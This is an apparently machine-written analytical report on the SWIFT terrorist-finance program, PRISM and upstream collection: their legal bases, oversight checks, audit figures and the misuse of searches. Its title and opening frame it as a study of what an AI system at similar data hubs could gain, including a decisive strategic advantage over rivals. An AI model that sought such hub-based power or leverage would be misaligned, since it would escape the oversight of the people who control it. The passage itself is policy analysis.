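# What governments gained from SWIFT data, PRISM, upstream collection and Tempora, and what it implies for an AI at similar hubs

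## How control of a hub gives access to other people's information

Many communication networks have hubs, points through which an unusually large share of messages, payments or data passes. A government that gains access to a hub, either physically or by serving legal orders on the company that runs it, can obtain the communications of people all over the world without going near them. The United States and Britain have done this on a large scale since 2001, and there is enough public information about four of their programs to study them.

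The oldest of the four programs is the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which the US Treasury began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It obtains records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Under PRISM, which dates from 2007, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gets the communications of chosen foreign users from American internet companies such as Google and Microsoft. Upstream collection, which Congress gave a statutory basis in 2008, takes communications from the cables and switches of the telecommunications companies that carry internet traffic across the United States. Tempora, which the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ was running by 2011, copied traffic from undersea cables that come ashore in Britain and stored it briefly so that analysts could search it. Newspapers revealed the Treasury program in 2006. The other three became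 public through documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

People who worry about powerful AI ask what these programs achieved because an AI system, or the company running it, may come to operate at similar hubs and could read far more of the data passing through them than any human agency has. Some of them argue that this would give the system or company a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals.

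### Why networks form hubs

Network theory describes a network as nodes (banks, computers, people) and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has, and in most large networks degree is very unequal. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), draws on several explanations for this. One is preferential attachment, in which newcomers to a growing network tend to link to nodes that already have many links. In the simplest version of the model, a node's chance of getting each new link is proportional to its degree, so a bank with 200 partners is ten times as likely to get the next one as a bank with 20, and a small early lead becomes a large one.

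A central hub is also cheaper, since connecting 1,000 banks directly to one another takes 499,500 links, while connecting them to one central service takes 1,000. The service also becomes more useful to each bank as others join. A rival then has to offer something better and persuade many users to move at about the same time, which is harder.

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, grew in this way. Banks used to send cross-border payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system. Its competitors in Europe and America did not want to depend on it, so a group of them founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. When the network went live in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 1997 the European Commission had concluded that SWIFT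 held a monopoly in international payment messages, and an open-access rule followed, which brought in more institutions. SWIFT's *Who we are* gives a current membership of more than 12,500 institutions in over 220 countries and territories, which send about 53 million messages on an average day.

These messages are instructions, and no money moves through SWIFT itself. If a firm in Nairobi pays a supplier in Hamburg, its bank sends a message giving the payer, the payee, their accounts and the amount. The banks then settle by adjusting balances in accounts they hold with each other or with an intermediary. So the hub carries a written record of who is paying whom. SWIFT changed its message formats in 2006–2007, and again in 2010, so that banks could include more detail about the customer behind a payment. It made the first change in response to international standards against terrorist financing.

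The internet has hubs too, because traffic between continents needs physical lines. Its designers wanted a distributed network in which data would take another route if one was blocked, and in the 1990s many people, including President Clinton, thought that governments could not control it. But undersea cables carry over 99% of intercontinental traffic, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, and there are only about 500 of them. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

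Traffic also concentrates at internet exchange points, the sites where networks connect and hand data to each other. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever, 2025) reports 1,065 of them in the industry's registry as of January 2023. The United States had 191, about half of all countries had just one, and 50 countries had none.

Since then the large internet companies have probably become the most important hubs. *The State of the Network* (2026), by TeleGeography, a firm that sells data on the telecommunications industry, attributes almost three quarters of the world's international bandwidth demand in 2024 to content and cloud networks, mostly those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. On the main Atlantic, Pacific and intra-Asian routes their share was at least 80%. In 2016, ordinary backbone carriers still accounted for the majority. The companies also increasingly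 own the cables. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60, up from 20 in 2017. Much of this traffic runs over private links that bypass the public exchanges, so an agency that listened only at exchange points would miss a growing part of it. The agency could get around this problem if it were able to serve orders on the companies themselves.

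Internet traffic is less concentrated than some estimates suggest. Farrell and Newman repeat an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia. Stronge, TeleGeography's research chief, rejects it in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* and thinks it unlikely that even the United States as a whole carried that share at any point in the preceding decade. Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, quotes his 2019 analysis, which found that only 23% of international internet capacity connected to the United States. That figure is evidence against the idea that nearly all traffic passes a single American listening post. But it leaves out data that American companies store abroad, so it is a poor guide to how much Washington could demand by legal order.

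### The panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect

Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power a hub can give. The panopticon effect is gaining information by controlling, or having legal power over, a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is gaining power by cutting others off from the hub. Neither kind of power is new. Before the First World War, London's position in trade, finance and insurance let British military planners see where strategic goods were going. Britain also made extensive plans to disrupt its enemies' economies by using its near monopoly over the communications behind international trade.

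SWIFT provides a modern case of each. After September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas (legally binding demands for records) and began to search SWIFT data for the transactions of suspected terrorists. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019) describes the aim as mapping terrorist networks and filling in missing links in investigations. Banks kept sending messages as before, and the program depended on their doing so.

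In March 2012 the European Union prohibited companies such as SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect them two days later, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran's central bank was among those disconnected. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations over its nuclear program, and many of the banks returned to the network in January 2016, after the EU had taken them off its sanctions list. European officials did not need to read any messages to cut the banks off. Disconnecting a bank even somewhat limits what governments can learn from the network, since the bank no longer sends messages there.

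Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use either effect only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that position. This requires laws that compel companies to act, agencies with the skill to apply them, and no overriding law or norm against it. SWIFT's history shows why both jurisdiction and institutions matter. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and the Task Force had no power to insist. Nine years later the US Treasury could compel access because it could issue enforceable subpoenas and SWIFT kept a mirror copy of its records at a data center in Virginia.

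A large economy does not make up for a lack of these institutions. In an interview for The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman points out that China and Japan also have big markets, but in many areas lack the hold over global networks that the United States has. Institutions also shaped how the United States could use its position on the internet. American law let the NSA compel internet and telecommunications companies to hand over data, but gave the government few tools for making those companies cut other countries off. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. In Europe, privacy law limits how much data internet providers may collect or store, which leaves less for governments to obtain from them.

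The jurisdiction condition is looser in practice than it sounds. SWIFT is a Belgian company under EU law, but it again suspended certain Iranian banks in November 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement and while the EU opposed new restrictions. SWIFT says it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman argue that it was responding to the threat of American sanctions, which seems more plausible given the timing. If they are right, a government's ability to hurt a hub's operator can sometimes substitute for formal legal authority.

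### Kinds of data and ways of collecting it

An email's content is its text and attachments. Its metadata is data about the communication, such as who sent it, to whom and when. For a phone call, the content is what the two people said, and the metadata includes their numbers and how long they talked. Payment messages don't fit this division well, because a name, an account and an amount are most of what they contain, but investigators use these details much as they use phone records, to work out who deals with whom.

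Targeted collection starts from a named person, an account or a selector, which is an identifier such as an email address or phone number used to pick out communications. An analyst who supplies a suspected arms dealer's email address receives the messages to and from it. These include what other people wrote to him, whether or not those people interest her, which is called incidental collection. Bulk interception collects a whole stream of traffic first, then filters and searches it.

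PRISM is targeted and Tempora was bulk. The other two programs are harder to classify. Upstream collection uses selectors, but equipment on the network has to scan passing traffic to find them. The Treasury receives far more SWIFT records than its analysts ever look at, and they search those records by name. Targeted collection can tell an agency more about someone it already suspects. Bulk collection might also turn up someone the agency has never heard of, or let it look back at what a new suspect was doing last week, but it means storing a great deal of information about people who have done nothing wrong.

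### From access to leverage

Farrell and Newman make a good case that hubs gave the United States access, meaning the ability to obtain data whether or not anyone looks at it. Their evidence that the data were worth having is weaker. They write that the panopticon effect helps a state counter its adversaries' moves and conduct negotiations, but they rely on press reports, a former Treasury official and a favourable review by the European Commission for what SWIFT data delivered. This is reasonable in an article about the structure of networks, but it leaves open whether and how obtaining the data led to power over anyone. That also requires analysis, yield and leverage.

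Analysis can fail because there is too much data. If analysts spent ten seconds on each SWIFT message and worked eight hours a day, it would take more than 18,000 of them to keep up with an average day's traffic. Internet traffic is far larger. TeleGeography puts peak traffic at the exchange in Frankfurt above 14 terabits a second, or roughly 6,300 terabytes an hour. Agencies use computers for nearly all of the searching, but a computer returns what its search terms describe, and a person still has to judge whether the result means anything. An organisation's analytic capacity is how much of the collected data it can search, read and understand, and this can be a tiny part of what it has access to. Encryption can reduce it further, since an agency may hold a complete copy of a message that it cannot read.

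Good analysis may still yield very little. A program's yield is its counterfactual contribution, the part of a result that would have come later, taken more resources or not come at all without the program. The amount of data collected and the number of reports written don't measure this. If analysts find a message about a planned bombing, translate it correctly and pass it on within the hour, but the police are already watching the plotters because a neighbour called them, the outcome would have been the same without the analysts' work. Yield is very hard for outsiders to measure because agencies keep their cases secret and have an obvious interest in publicising the successes.

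Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by using, or threatening to use, what one knows. Useful knowledge does not always give a government leverage. A government may learn how a rival pays for its missiles but have no means of stopping the payments. Or it may have the means but hold back, because acting would reveal the source and the rival would switch to another channel. A negotiator who has read the other side's instructions knows how far they can go, but this helps only if her own government wants a deal within that range.

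Disconnecting Iran from SWIFT put pressure on the country by denying its banks a service. It would not count as leverage in this sense, because it would have worked equally well if no official had ever seen a SWIFT message.

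## The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and SWIFT's payment messages

The Treasury's first orders to SWIFT relied on the mirror copy in Virginia, which held the same messages as a server in the Netherlands. An order served in the United States could therefore reach even a payment from a bank in Lyon to a bank in Milan. The New York Times revealed the program on June 23, 2006.

### How the United States lost part of its access and got it back

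Later in 2006, European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken EU law by handing over the records. SWIFT redesigned its network, partly in response. From January 1, 2010, it ran one processing zone in the United States and another in the European Union. It stopped keeping copies of messages between European banks in Virginia, so the US government could no longer obtain them with its own order alone.

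American and European officials had anticipated this and negotiated an interim agreement, meant to run for nine months from February 1, 2010. According to the Investigative Project on Terrorism's *EU Extends Terrorist Financing Cooperation*, it would have let investigators request the names, addresses and national identification numbers attached to payments. EU ministers approved it on November 30, 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The Parliament vetoed it on February 11, by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to sending data in bulk, most of it about people not suspected of anything, and to the weak remedies for Europeans if the Treasury misused it. Many also thought the ministers had tried to bypass them.

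After the vote, the Treasury could still order SWIFT to hand over what it stored in the American zone, so Abrams overstated the loss in *New U.S.-EU Agreement on Tracking Terrorist Financing Possible by Summer* by writing that the vote had "effectively eliminated" the program. Much of the program's SWIFT data comes from American sources, according to The Hill's *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*, an article from inside the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog. But the loss was large enough to worry both sides. In its proposal for a new agreement, the European Commission (2010) described the volume of data affected by SWIFT's new design as significant.

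Negotiators initialled a second agreement on June 11, 2010. The Parliament approved it on July 8, and it took effect on August 1. CSIS's *Protecting Lives and Data*, published in the week of the vote, presented the decision as a test of whether Europe would remain a strong security partner. By then the Parliament had won some changes that required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check every request before SWIFT handed over European data and gave the EU its own overseer at the Treasury.

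The agreement also lets European police ask the Treasury to run searches for them. They and Europol made 15 such requests in the first six months and 508 in the three years to November 2021, or about 14 a month. *EU-US Cooperation in Counter-Terrorism* (Thieme, 2018) describes the EU as having outsourced this kind of financial intelligence to the United States. That dependence probably helps explain why the agreement has survived several transatlantic quarrels over privacy. *The Latest Skirmish in the Transatlantic Data Wars* (Propp, 2020) describes one quarrel, over the program's own privacy practices, that fed a wider dispute about sending Europeans' data to America.

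The Treasury's legal power to demand records was only part of what made SWIFT usable for surveillance. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that law intervened at critical points in the network's history, and names four legal processes that created the conditions for surveillance: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. Each term can be matched fairly easily to something in SWIFT's history. The open-access rule that followed the Commission's monopoly finding in 1997 herded more institutions into one network. A single company's system came to enclose messages that had once crossed many telegraph and telex lines. International standards against terrorist financing led SWIFT to add details about the customer behind each payment, which made the records more legible to anyone searching by name. The arguments over servers in Virginia and Europe were about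 whose law applied to the data. Most of the people who made these choices were thinking about competition, reliability or crime, and their choices made surveillance possible without any of them needing to plan it.

### One payment message and one search

Suppose the firm in Nairobi from the earlier example pays its supplier in Hamburg for some pumps. Its bank's message might contain the following, with every entry invented:

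| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and amount | March 14, €18,400 |
| Payer | Firm's name, street address in Nairobi, account number |
| Payer's bank | Name and branch |
| Recipient's bank | Name and branch |
| Recipient | Supplier's name, street address in Hamburg, account number |
| Purpose | Invoice 2291, pump parts |

Some messages also include a bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for cargo. An investigator who reads the message learns who paid whom, when, how much and for what stated purpose, but not what else is in either account, who really controls the two companies, or whether the goods exist.

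The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives the most detailed public account of how such a message could reach her. It is the sixth in a series of reviews by EU and American officials, and covers December 2018 to November 2021. In most of those months the Treasury sent SWIFT a new request covering four weeks of data. Each request lists types of message (such as customer transfers or transfers between banks) and parts of the world, rather than individual payments. Treasury analysts choose these based on current threats and on which types and regions have proved useful before. Lawyers then review the draft, and the director of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury's sanctions office, gives final approval.

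The Treasury takes 17% of SWIFT's message types. The share of traffic it takes could be much higher or lower, because some types are far more common than others.

Europol receives a copy of the request, which averaged 136 pages during the review period. Europol must verify that the data are necessary for fighting terrorism and that the request is as narrow as possible. Verification took two days on average, and Europol has never found that a request failed the test. But its comments have made the requests more detailed. The first ones named only two leaders of Al-Qaida, and the Treasury later added more suspects and more evidence about threats.

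This check deserves little weight for two reasons. Europol never sees the data, so it can judge only whether, for example, transfers between East Africa and Germany matter to counter-terrorism in general. It also benefits from the program, since almost half of the leads go to Europol and EU governments. The European Commission seems aware of the problem, and stresses that Europol's work with the Treasury on identifying threats must stay separate from its job of verifying requests.

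Once Europol approves, SWIFT must deliver the data. If that month's request covers customer transfers between Kenya and Germany, the message about the pumps goes to the Treasury, which keeps it on a system not connected to any other database. Nobody has read the message or suspects either firm, and it stays unread unless it matches someone's search. The agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling, so the Treasury may not run software over the whole collection to look for suspicious patterns.

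Now suppose police arrest a man for sending money to the Islamic State and find the Hamburg supplier's account number in his phone. A Treasury analyst enters the number and must give her reason for connecting it to terrorism before the system will run the search. The system also aborts searches that could return more than 10,000 results. Overseers can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification and block any that seem too broad or too weakly connected to terrorism. If they allow this search, the results may include the Nairobi firm's payment and those of the supplier's other customers.

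The analyst opens the message, sees an ordinary invoice and closes it a few seconds later, as happens with most of the messages that analysts open. If a payment looks relevant, she writes a summary of it, called a lead. The Treasury can send the lead to police in America, Europe or elsewhere once the overseers have finished with the search and a manager has approved. The police can use the lead to find other evidence but cannot present the lead itself in a criminal trial.

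The system automatically deletes messages that no analyst has extracted, within five years of the Treasury receiving them. Opening a message, even for a few seconds, counts as extracting it and removes the five-year limit. The Treasury is supposed to keep extracted messages only as long as an investigation needs them, but in three years it identified none to delete. The EU's reviewers got no assurance that it would ever delete messages its analysts had opened and found useless. So the Treasury could keep the pump payment longer if an analyst opened it and decided it was irrelevant than if nobody had looked at it. By 2022 the Treasury was developing a way to put messages found irrelevant back under the five-year limit.

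Deletion has also gone wrong at least once. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it still held raw messages from March and April 2015, which someone had saved by mistake while moving data between storage systems. Auditors had witnessed the copying. Analysts could not search these messages, and the Treasury deleted them a week later.

### How well outsiders can check the program

Analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years, an average of 828 a month. The overseers, most of whom worked for SWIFT and one of whom was appointed by the Commission, reviewed them all within one working day. They queried 697, mostly as routine audits, and blocked 114. They stopped 22 of those as the analyst ran them and blocked the other 92 after reviewing the logs. About half of the blocked searches had terms that were too broad, a misspelled name or two swapped digits in an account number. The other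 56 or so had a subject too far removed from terrorism.

A block rate of 0.38% could mean that the analysts are careful, which is plausible because they know someone checks every search, or that the overseers are easy to satisfy. The overseers' workload is at least manageable, at roughly 40 searches per working day. There is also some evidence that they apply a real standard, since they did not approve every request from Europe. The Treasury said that 44 of the 508 requests, almost 9%, needed more evidence of a link to terrorism, and it did not process them during the review period. European police do not get the training that Treasury analysts do, so one would expect more of their requests to fall short.

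The EU's reviewers also examined 20 searches, chosen at random in advance, and found nothing wrong. But if 5% of all the searches (almost 1,500) had been improper, a random sample of 20 would still have had a 36% chance of missing them all (0.95^20). The reviewers also could not see some details of the 20 cases because they were classified. The overseers' review of every search is much better evidence.

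The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board finished its own review in November 2020. Its chairman said the program was well designed, valuable and appropriately protective of privacy. The board still recommended detailed written guidance for analysts and more training on handling information about Americans.

A European can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected her rights, but the agreement gives her no right to learn whether the Treasury has records of her payments. Nobody asked for this check in the three years.

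Neither SWIFT nor the Treasury publishes how many messages SWIFT hands over. The Treasury argues that detailed figures, combined with other public information, would show which message types and regions it collects, and that terrorists would then avoid them. This is a good argument against publishing figures for each region. It is weaker against publishing a single annual total, because many combinations of regions and message types could produce the same number. A sudden jump in the total might still reveal that the Treasury had added a large country. The Treasury has disclosed only that the volume was slightly higher in this period.

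The total is probably very large. If the Treasury received just 1% of the 53 million messages that SWIFT now carries on an average day, five years of data would contain almost a billion messages.

The agreement also requires the reviewers to examine how many messages analysts accessed. When they asked, the Treasury gave them the number of searches instead because, it said, one search may return many messages or none. For the same reason, the number of searches is a poor substitute. Outsiders cannot work out how many people's payments the analysts have read, or what fraction of the collected data has ever been useful.

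These figures are also getting old. The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), a shorter report to the Parliament and the EU governments, said the next review would take place in early 2024. As of December 2026, no published report of that review appears to exist.

### Whether the searches stay within terrorism

The Treasury may search the data only to investigate terrorism and its financing, not to look for tax evaders or help American companies win contracts. But the agreement defines terrorism broadly. The definition covers acts that involve violence, endanger life or risk damage to property or infrastructure, if they aim to intimidate a population, coerce a government or seriously destabilise a country. It also covers people and organisations that give such acts financial, material or technological support. So the strength of the limit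 depends on whom the Treasury considers a terrorist or a supporter of one.

This has already changed somewhat. In its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, the Treasury recommended adding three jurisdictions to its monthly requests because of the threat from racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists. It also recommended dropping three less useful jurisdictions and two message types. The review names none of them. The addition seems consistent with the agreement, since bombings by white supremacists are terrorism too. But a new threat assessment was enough to expose many more people's payments in three jurisdictions to collection, without any change to the agreement.

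The United States has since applied the terrorist label more widely. In 2025 it designated several Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organisations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* announces sanctions on Autistici Inventati, an organisation based in Italy that supplies digital infrastructure and tools. The Office of Foreign Assets Control imposed these sanctions, and its director also approves the monthly requests to SWIFT.

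A designation like this could affect the searches. An analyst needs prior information connecting her subject to terrorism, and she could cite the designation as that information. If the overseers accepted the designation, she could look up the organisation's accounts and see who had sent it money, including donors with no interest in violence. But no public source shows that this has happened, or that the 2026 designations have changed the SWIFT requests or searches.

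Two things would limit the effect. The Treasury does not receive data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers within Europe, so a donation sent through it from Munich to Rome would not be in the collection. The overseers could also block a search. They have blocked searches because the subject was too distant from terrorism, but the public record does not show whether they would challenge an American decision that a group is terrorist.

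### The NSA's reported separate access

These safeguards apply to the Treasury's program. In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had been targeting SWIFT on its own. According to Der Spiegel, one of its methods was to read the traffic to the printers that banks used for SWIFT messages. If so, the agency could get payment messages without an overseer, a five-year limit or a request to Europol.

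The European Parliament responded in October by voting 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension. It could not suspend the agreement itself. The Commission, which could propose a suspension, held formal consultations with the United States and announced in November that it had found no proof of a breach.

The agreement survived because of American assurances, which the United States renewed for the 2022 review. According to the European Commission's report, the United States said that since August 2010 no US department or agency had collected payment messages from SWIFT in the EU except under the agreement, and that the government had served no other subpoenas for data stored there. The Treasury's written answer, reproduced in an annex to the report, covers only the Treasury. The difference may just be loose drafting. But even the broader version covers only messages collected from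 SWIFT in the EU, so it would remain true if the NSA had taken the same messages from a bank's printer or from a cable outside Europe.

Possible evidence that the NSA had used this gap emerged in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published what appeared to be stolen NSA files. Some of them suggested that the agency had broken into EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks in the Middle East to SWIFT. EastNets denied that its systems had been compromised. If the files were right, the NSA had found a way to read SWIFT messages without breaking any promise the United States had made, because EastNets is separate from SWIFT and based outside the EU.

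## PRISM and upstream collection under Section 702

The Treasury may search SWIFT records only to investigate terrorism. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the NSA a broader power over American internet and telecommunications companies. Congress added the section in 2008 to replace the Protect America Act, a temporary law from August 2007. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but companies must still hand over data because a court approval from before the lapse has not expired.

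### What the government can demand

For most surveillance under the Act, the government needs a separate court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, such as a government or terrorist group, or an agent of one. Section 702 removed both requirements for foreigners outside the United States. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write certifications, each covering one category of intelligence, with rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews these documents and can approve them for up to a year at a time, but it does not rule on individual targets.

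The categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the drug trade. The court sometimes refuses a certification. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), it denied the one for the drug trade in February 2025 and approved a new version in April.

Before targeting an email address or phone number, an analyst must reasonably believe that every known user is abroad and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The analyst must also expect the target to have, receive or send information in one of the approved categories. The target doesn't have to be suspected of wrongdoing, so a trade official or a missile engineer could qualify because of what they know.

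The number of Section 702 targets more than tripled between 2016 and 2025. POGO's *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance* gives 106,469 for 2016 and 204,968 for 2019. ODNI estimated 349,823 for 2025, a figure that also appears in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). A target can be a person, a group or an organisation, and may use several addresses, so there are probably more selectors than targets.

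Once the court has approved a certification, the government can send companies written directives ordering them to help collect the targets' communications. A company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the law also protects companies from liability for complying. They need this protection because another federal law lets customers sue a company that improperly discloses their messages.

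### One email address, two routes

Suppose an NSA analyst believes that a man in Istanbul uses a Gmail account and is selling missile parts. She records why she thinks he is foreign, abroad and likely to discuss weapons. His email address then becomes a selector.

Under PRISM, the government sends the dealer's address to Google, which has to hand over the account's communications. The NSA gets them through the FBI or with its help. They arrive as separate messages to or from the dealer, including his sister's holiday plans as well as his customers' orders. If the NSA learns that he has flown to New York, it has to stop collecting.

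Google can only supply messages it can read. If the dealer moves to a service with end-to-end encryption, where only the people in a conversation hold the keys, the company running it cannot hand over readable text, though it may still have account details and connection records.

In upstream collection, equipment on the network of a carrier such as AT&T searches passing traffic for the same address. An email travels as small packets of data. The equipment searches sets of packets that a device can put together into something intelligible, which the NSA calls transactions. A transaction may be one email or something much larger. If the address appears anywhere in a transaction, the equipment can copy all of it.

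Upstream collection can reach messages that no American email company stores. If the dealer uses a Turkish provider, for example, the NSA cannot send that provider a directive, but some of his email may still cross an American cable. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, Judge John Bates accepted that upstream collection could obtain valuable messages the NSA could not get in other ways.

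The NSA also used technical measures to exclude messages between people who were both in the United States. These measures sometimes failed because the routing information on each stage of an email's journey identifies only the machines at the two ends of that stage. If two people in Ohio email each other and their provider routes the message through a server in Ireland, collection equipment on the Atlantic stage may classify it as foreign.

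### Why upstream collected more unrelated messages

Until 2017 the NSA used upstream equipment to collect messages that mentioned a selector as well as messages to or from it. Suppose someone in Dubai asks a friend in Karachi to send some drawings to the dealer, and includes the dealer's email address. The NSA could collect that message even though neither of them is a target. This could lead analysts to a buyer they had never heard of, but the NSA could also collect a journalist's email to her editor because she had pasted in the address. PRISM did not collect messages that only mentioned the address, because it started from the dealer's own account.

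Upstream collection also picked up what the NSA called multi-communication transactions, which bundle several messages. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, the provider may send the contents of many emails at once. If one of them contained the dealer's address, the NSA received them all. In 2011 its equipment generally could not tell a bundle from a single message when collecting it.

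The surveillance court approved the program in 2008 without knowing that the NSA was taking whole transactions, which the government first disclosed in May 2011. Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

To answer his questions, the NSA examined a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the approximately 13.25 million it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. The results are in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing of Government's Supplement to Its Submissions* (2011). About 10% of the sample, or 5,081 transactions, were bundles. Analysts could readily identify the target as the active user, the person whose exchange with a provider had produced the bundle, in only 713 of these. In 2,668, more than half of the bundles, the active user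 was someone other than the target who was located abroad.

Ten of the bundles contained at least one email sent entirely within the United States. Nine of these bundles came from the same American user and held ten emails each. Of the ten emails, two contained a selector, three were purely domestic, and five were between the user and people who were abroad or whose location the NSA could not determine.

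From this sample, Bates estimated that each year the NSA was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles that contained a domestic message, and as many as 46,000 single domestic messages that mentioned a selector. The second estimate is much weaker because the NSA had not checked whether the single messages in its sample were domestic. Bates had to assume that a single message was no more likely to be domestic than a bundle was to contain a domestic message.

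Neither number shows how many Americans the collection affected, because a large number of messages could have come from a fairly small number of people. Each transaction in the sample represented about 263 in the full collection, so the one person responsible for nine transactions in the sample probably accounted for more than 2,000 in six months.

Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The NSA introduced stricter rules, and the court accepted them that November. The rules also barred analysts from searching upstream data using Americans' names, email addresses or other identifiers.

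In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been breaking this restriction much more often than it had disclosed. The court delayed its annual approval while the NSA looked for a solution. In April 2017 the NSA announced that it would stop collecting messages that were only about a target, and delete most of the internet data it had collected upstream. It acknowledged that it would lose some useful intelligence. Congress banned "about" collection in 2024, and PCLOB found in 2026 that this collection had not resumed. Upstream collection continues for messages to or from a target.

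So the NSA lost this form of access because it could not control what its own analysts did with the data. The companies were still cooperating, and the cables carried as much traffic as before.

### How much came through each route

Bates put the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year, or roughly 690,000 a day. About 91% came from PRISM and 9% from upstream collection. According to the Justice Department's filing, the source of these figures, the NSA obtained 127,718,854 communications through PRISM and 13,256,067 through upstream collection in the first half of 2011, excluding any it had deleted by mid-July.

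These figures aren't directly comparable, because the PRISM figure counts separate messages and the upstream figure counts transactions, which can bundle several messages together. The New York Times reporter Charlie Savage estimated the effect of this difference in *Do the upstream v. Prism collection numbers from Judge Bates' 2011 opinion add up?* (2016). An intelligence official had once given reporters an example of a bundle with 15 emails. If the average bundle held that many, the upstream total would rise from about 26.5 million to 63.6 million messages a year, and upstream's share would be about 20%.

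Nobody outside the government knows the true average, and Savage points out that 15 could be too high or too low. By the following year, he had obtained government documents and spoken to an intelligence official. *What the NSA Collects via 702* (Schneier, 2017) quotes his conclusion: "These numbers are wrong." PRISM probably supplied most of the messages in 2011, but 9% is better read as a minimum for upstream's share than as an estimate.

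The figures are also 15 years old. Since then, the number of targets has grown a lot, "about" collection has ended, and websites and email providers have begun encrypting much more of their traffic with users. Encryption makes selectors harder to find in passing traffic, but a company can still hand over messages it stores in readable form. So PRISM's share may well be higher today.

### Messages from people who were not targets

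Even when the system works as intended, it incidentally collects messages from Americans who are in contact with a target. The government has never published an estimate of how many people this affects.

Officials told lawmakers for more than a year that they were working on a number. Then in June 2017 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that an accurate count was still not feasible (Fortune, 2017). The NSA's review of a sample in 2011 suggests that it could at least produce a rough estimate. But that review took its analysts more than a month, and they had to examine some messages much more closely than they normally would. Checking the nationality of everyone in a new sample would further intrude on the privacy of people who are not targets.

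The best public evidence about these people comes from a Washington Post study by Barton Gellman, Julie Tate and Ashkan Soltani, published in July 2014. Snowden had given the paper about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations from 2009 to 2012, along with 7,900 documents, which the NSA had collected from more than 11,000 online accounts under Section 702. In the study, nine out of ten account holders were not targets. Almost half of the files contained names, email addresses or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. The agency had masked most of these details to protect the Americans' privacy.

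The ratio is less surprising than it sounds, because if a target exchanges emails with nine people, nine of the ten account holders in his file are not targets. The same would be true of an ordinary police wiretap. The ratio does not mean that nine in ten messages were unrelated to a target. More damagingly, the reporters found that the NSA had kept many conversations that its own analysts had described as useless, including love letters, medical records and pictures of children. Some of the people in the files had only visited a chat room that a target also used.

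The sample has serious limits because Snowden took what he could reach, and nobody has shown that it represents the whole collection. It also dates from before the NSA stopped "about" collection, so the proportion of unrelated people may have fallen. If the ratio still held, 349,823 targets would correspond to more than three million other account holders. This figure is very rough, since targets may have several accounts and many of their contacts will overlap.

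### Searches for Americans

Once the NSA has collected an American's messages to a target, other agencies may be able to find them without a warrant. An FBI agent can search the data available to the FBI for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. In 2025 the FBI had access to data from about 3% of targets, or roughly 10,600. It does not receive unprocessed upstream data.

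These searches became the main political dispute over Section 702 after the FBI misused them. According to a court opinion that the government released in 2023, FBI staff had searched for people arrested during protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Searches for Americans have since fallen sharply:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
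| 2024 | 5,518 |
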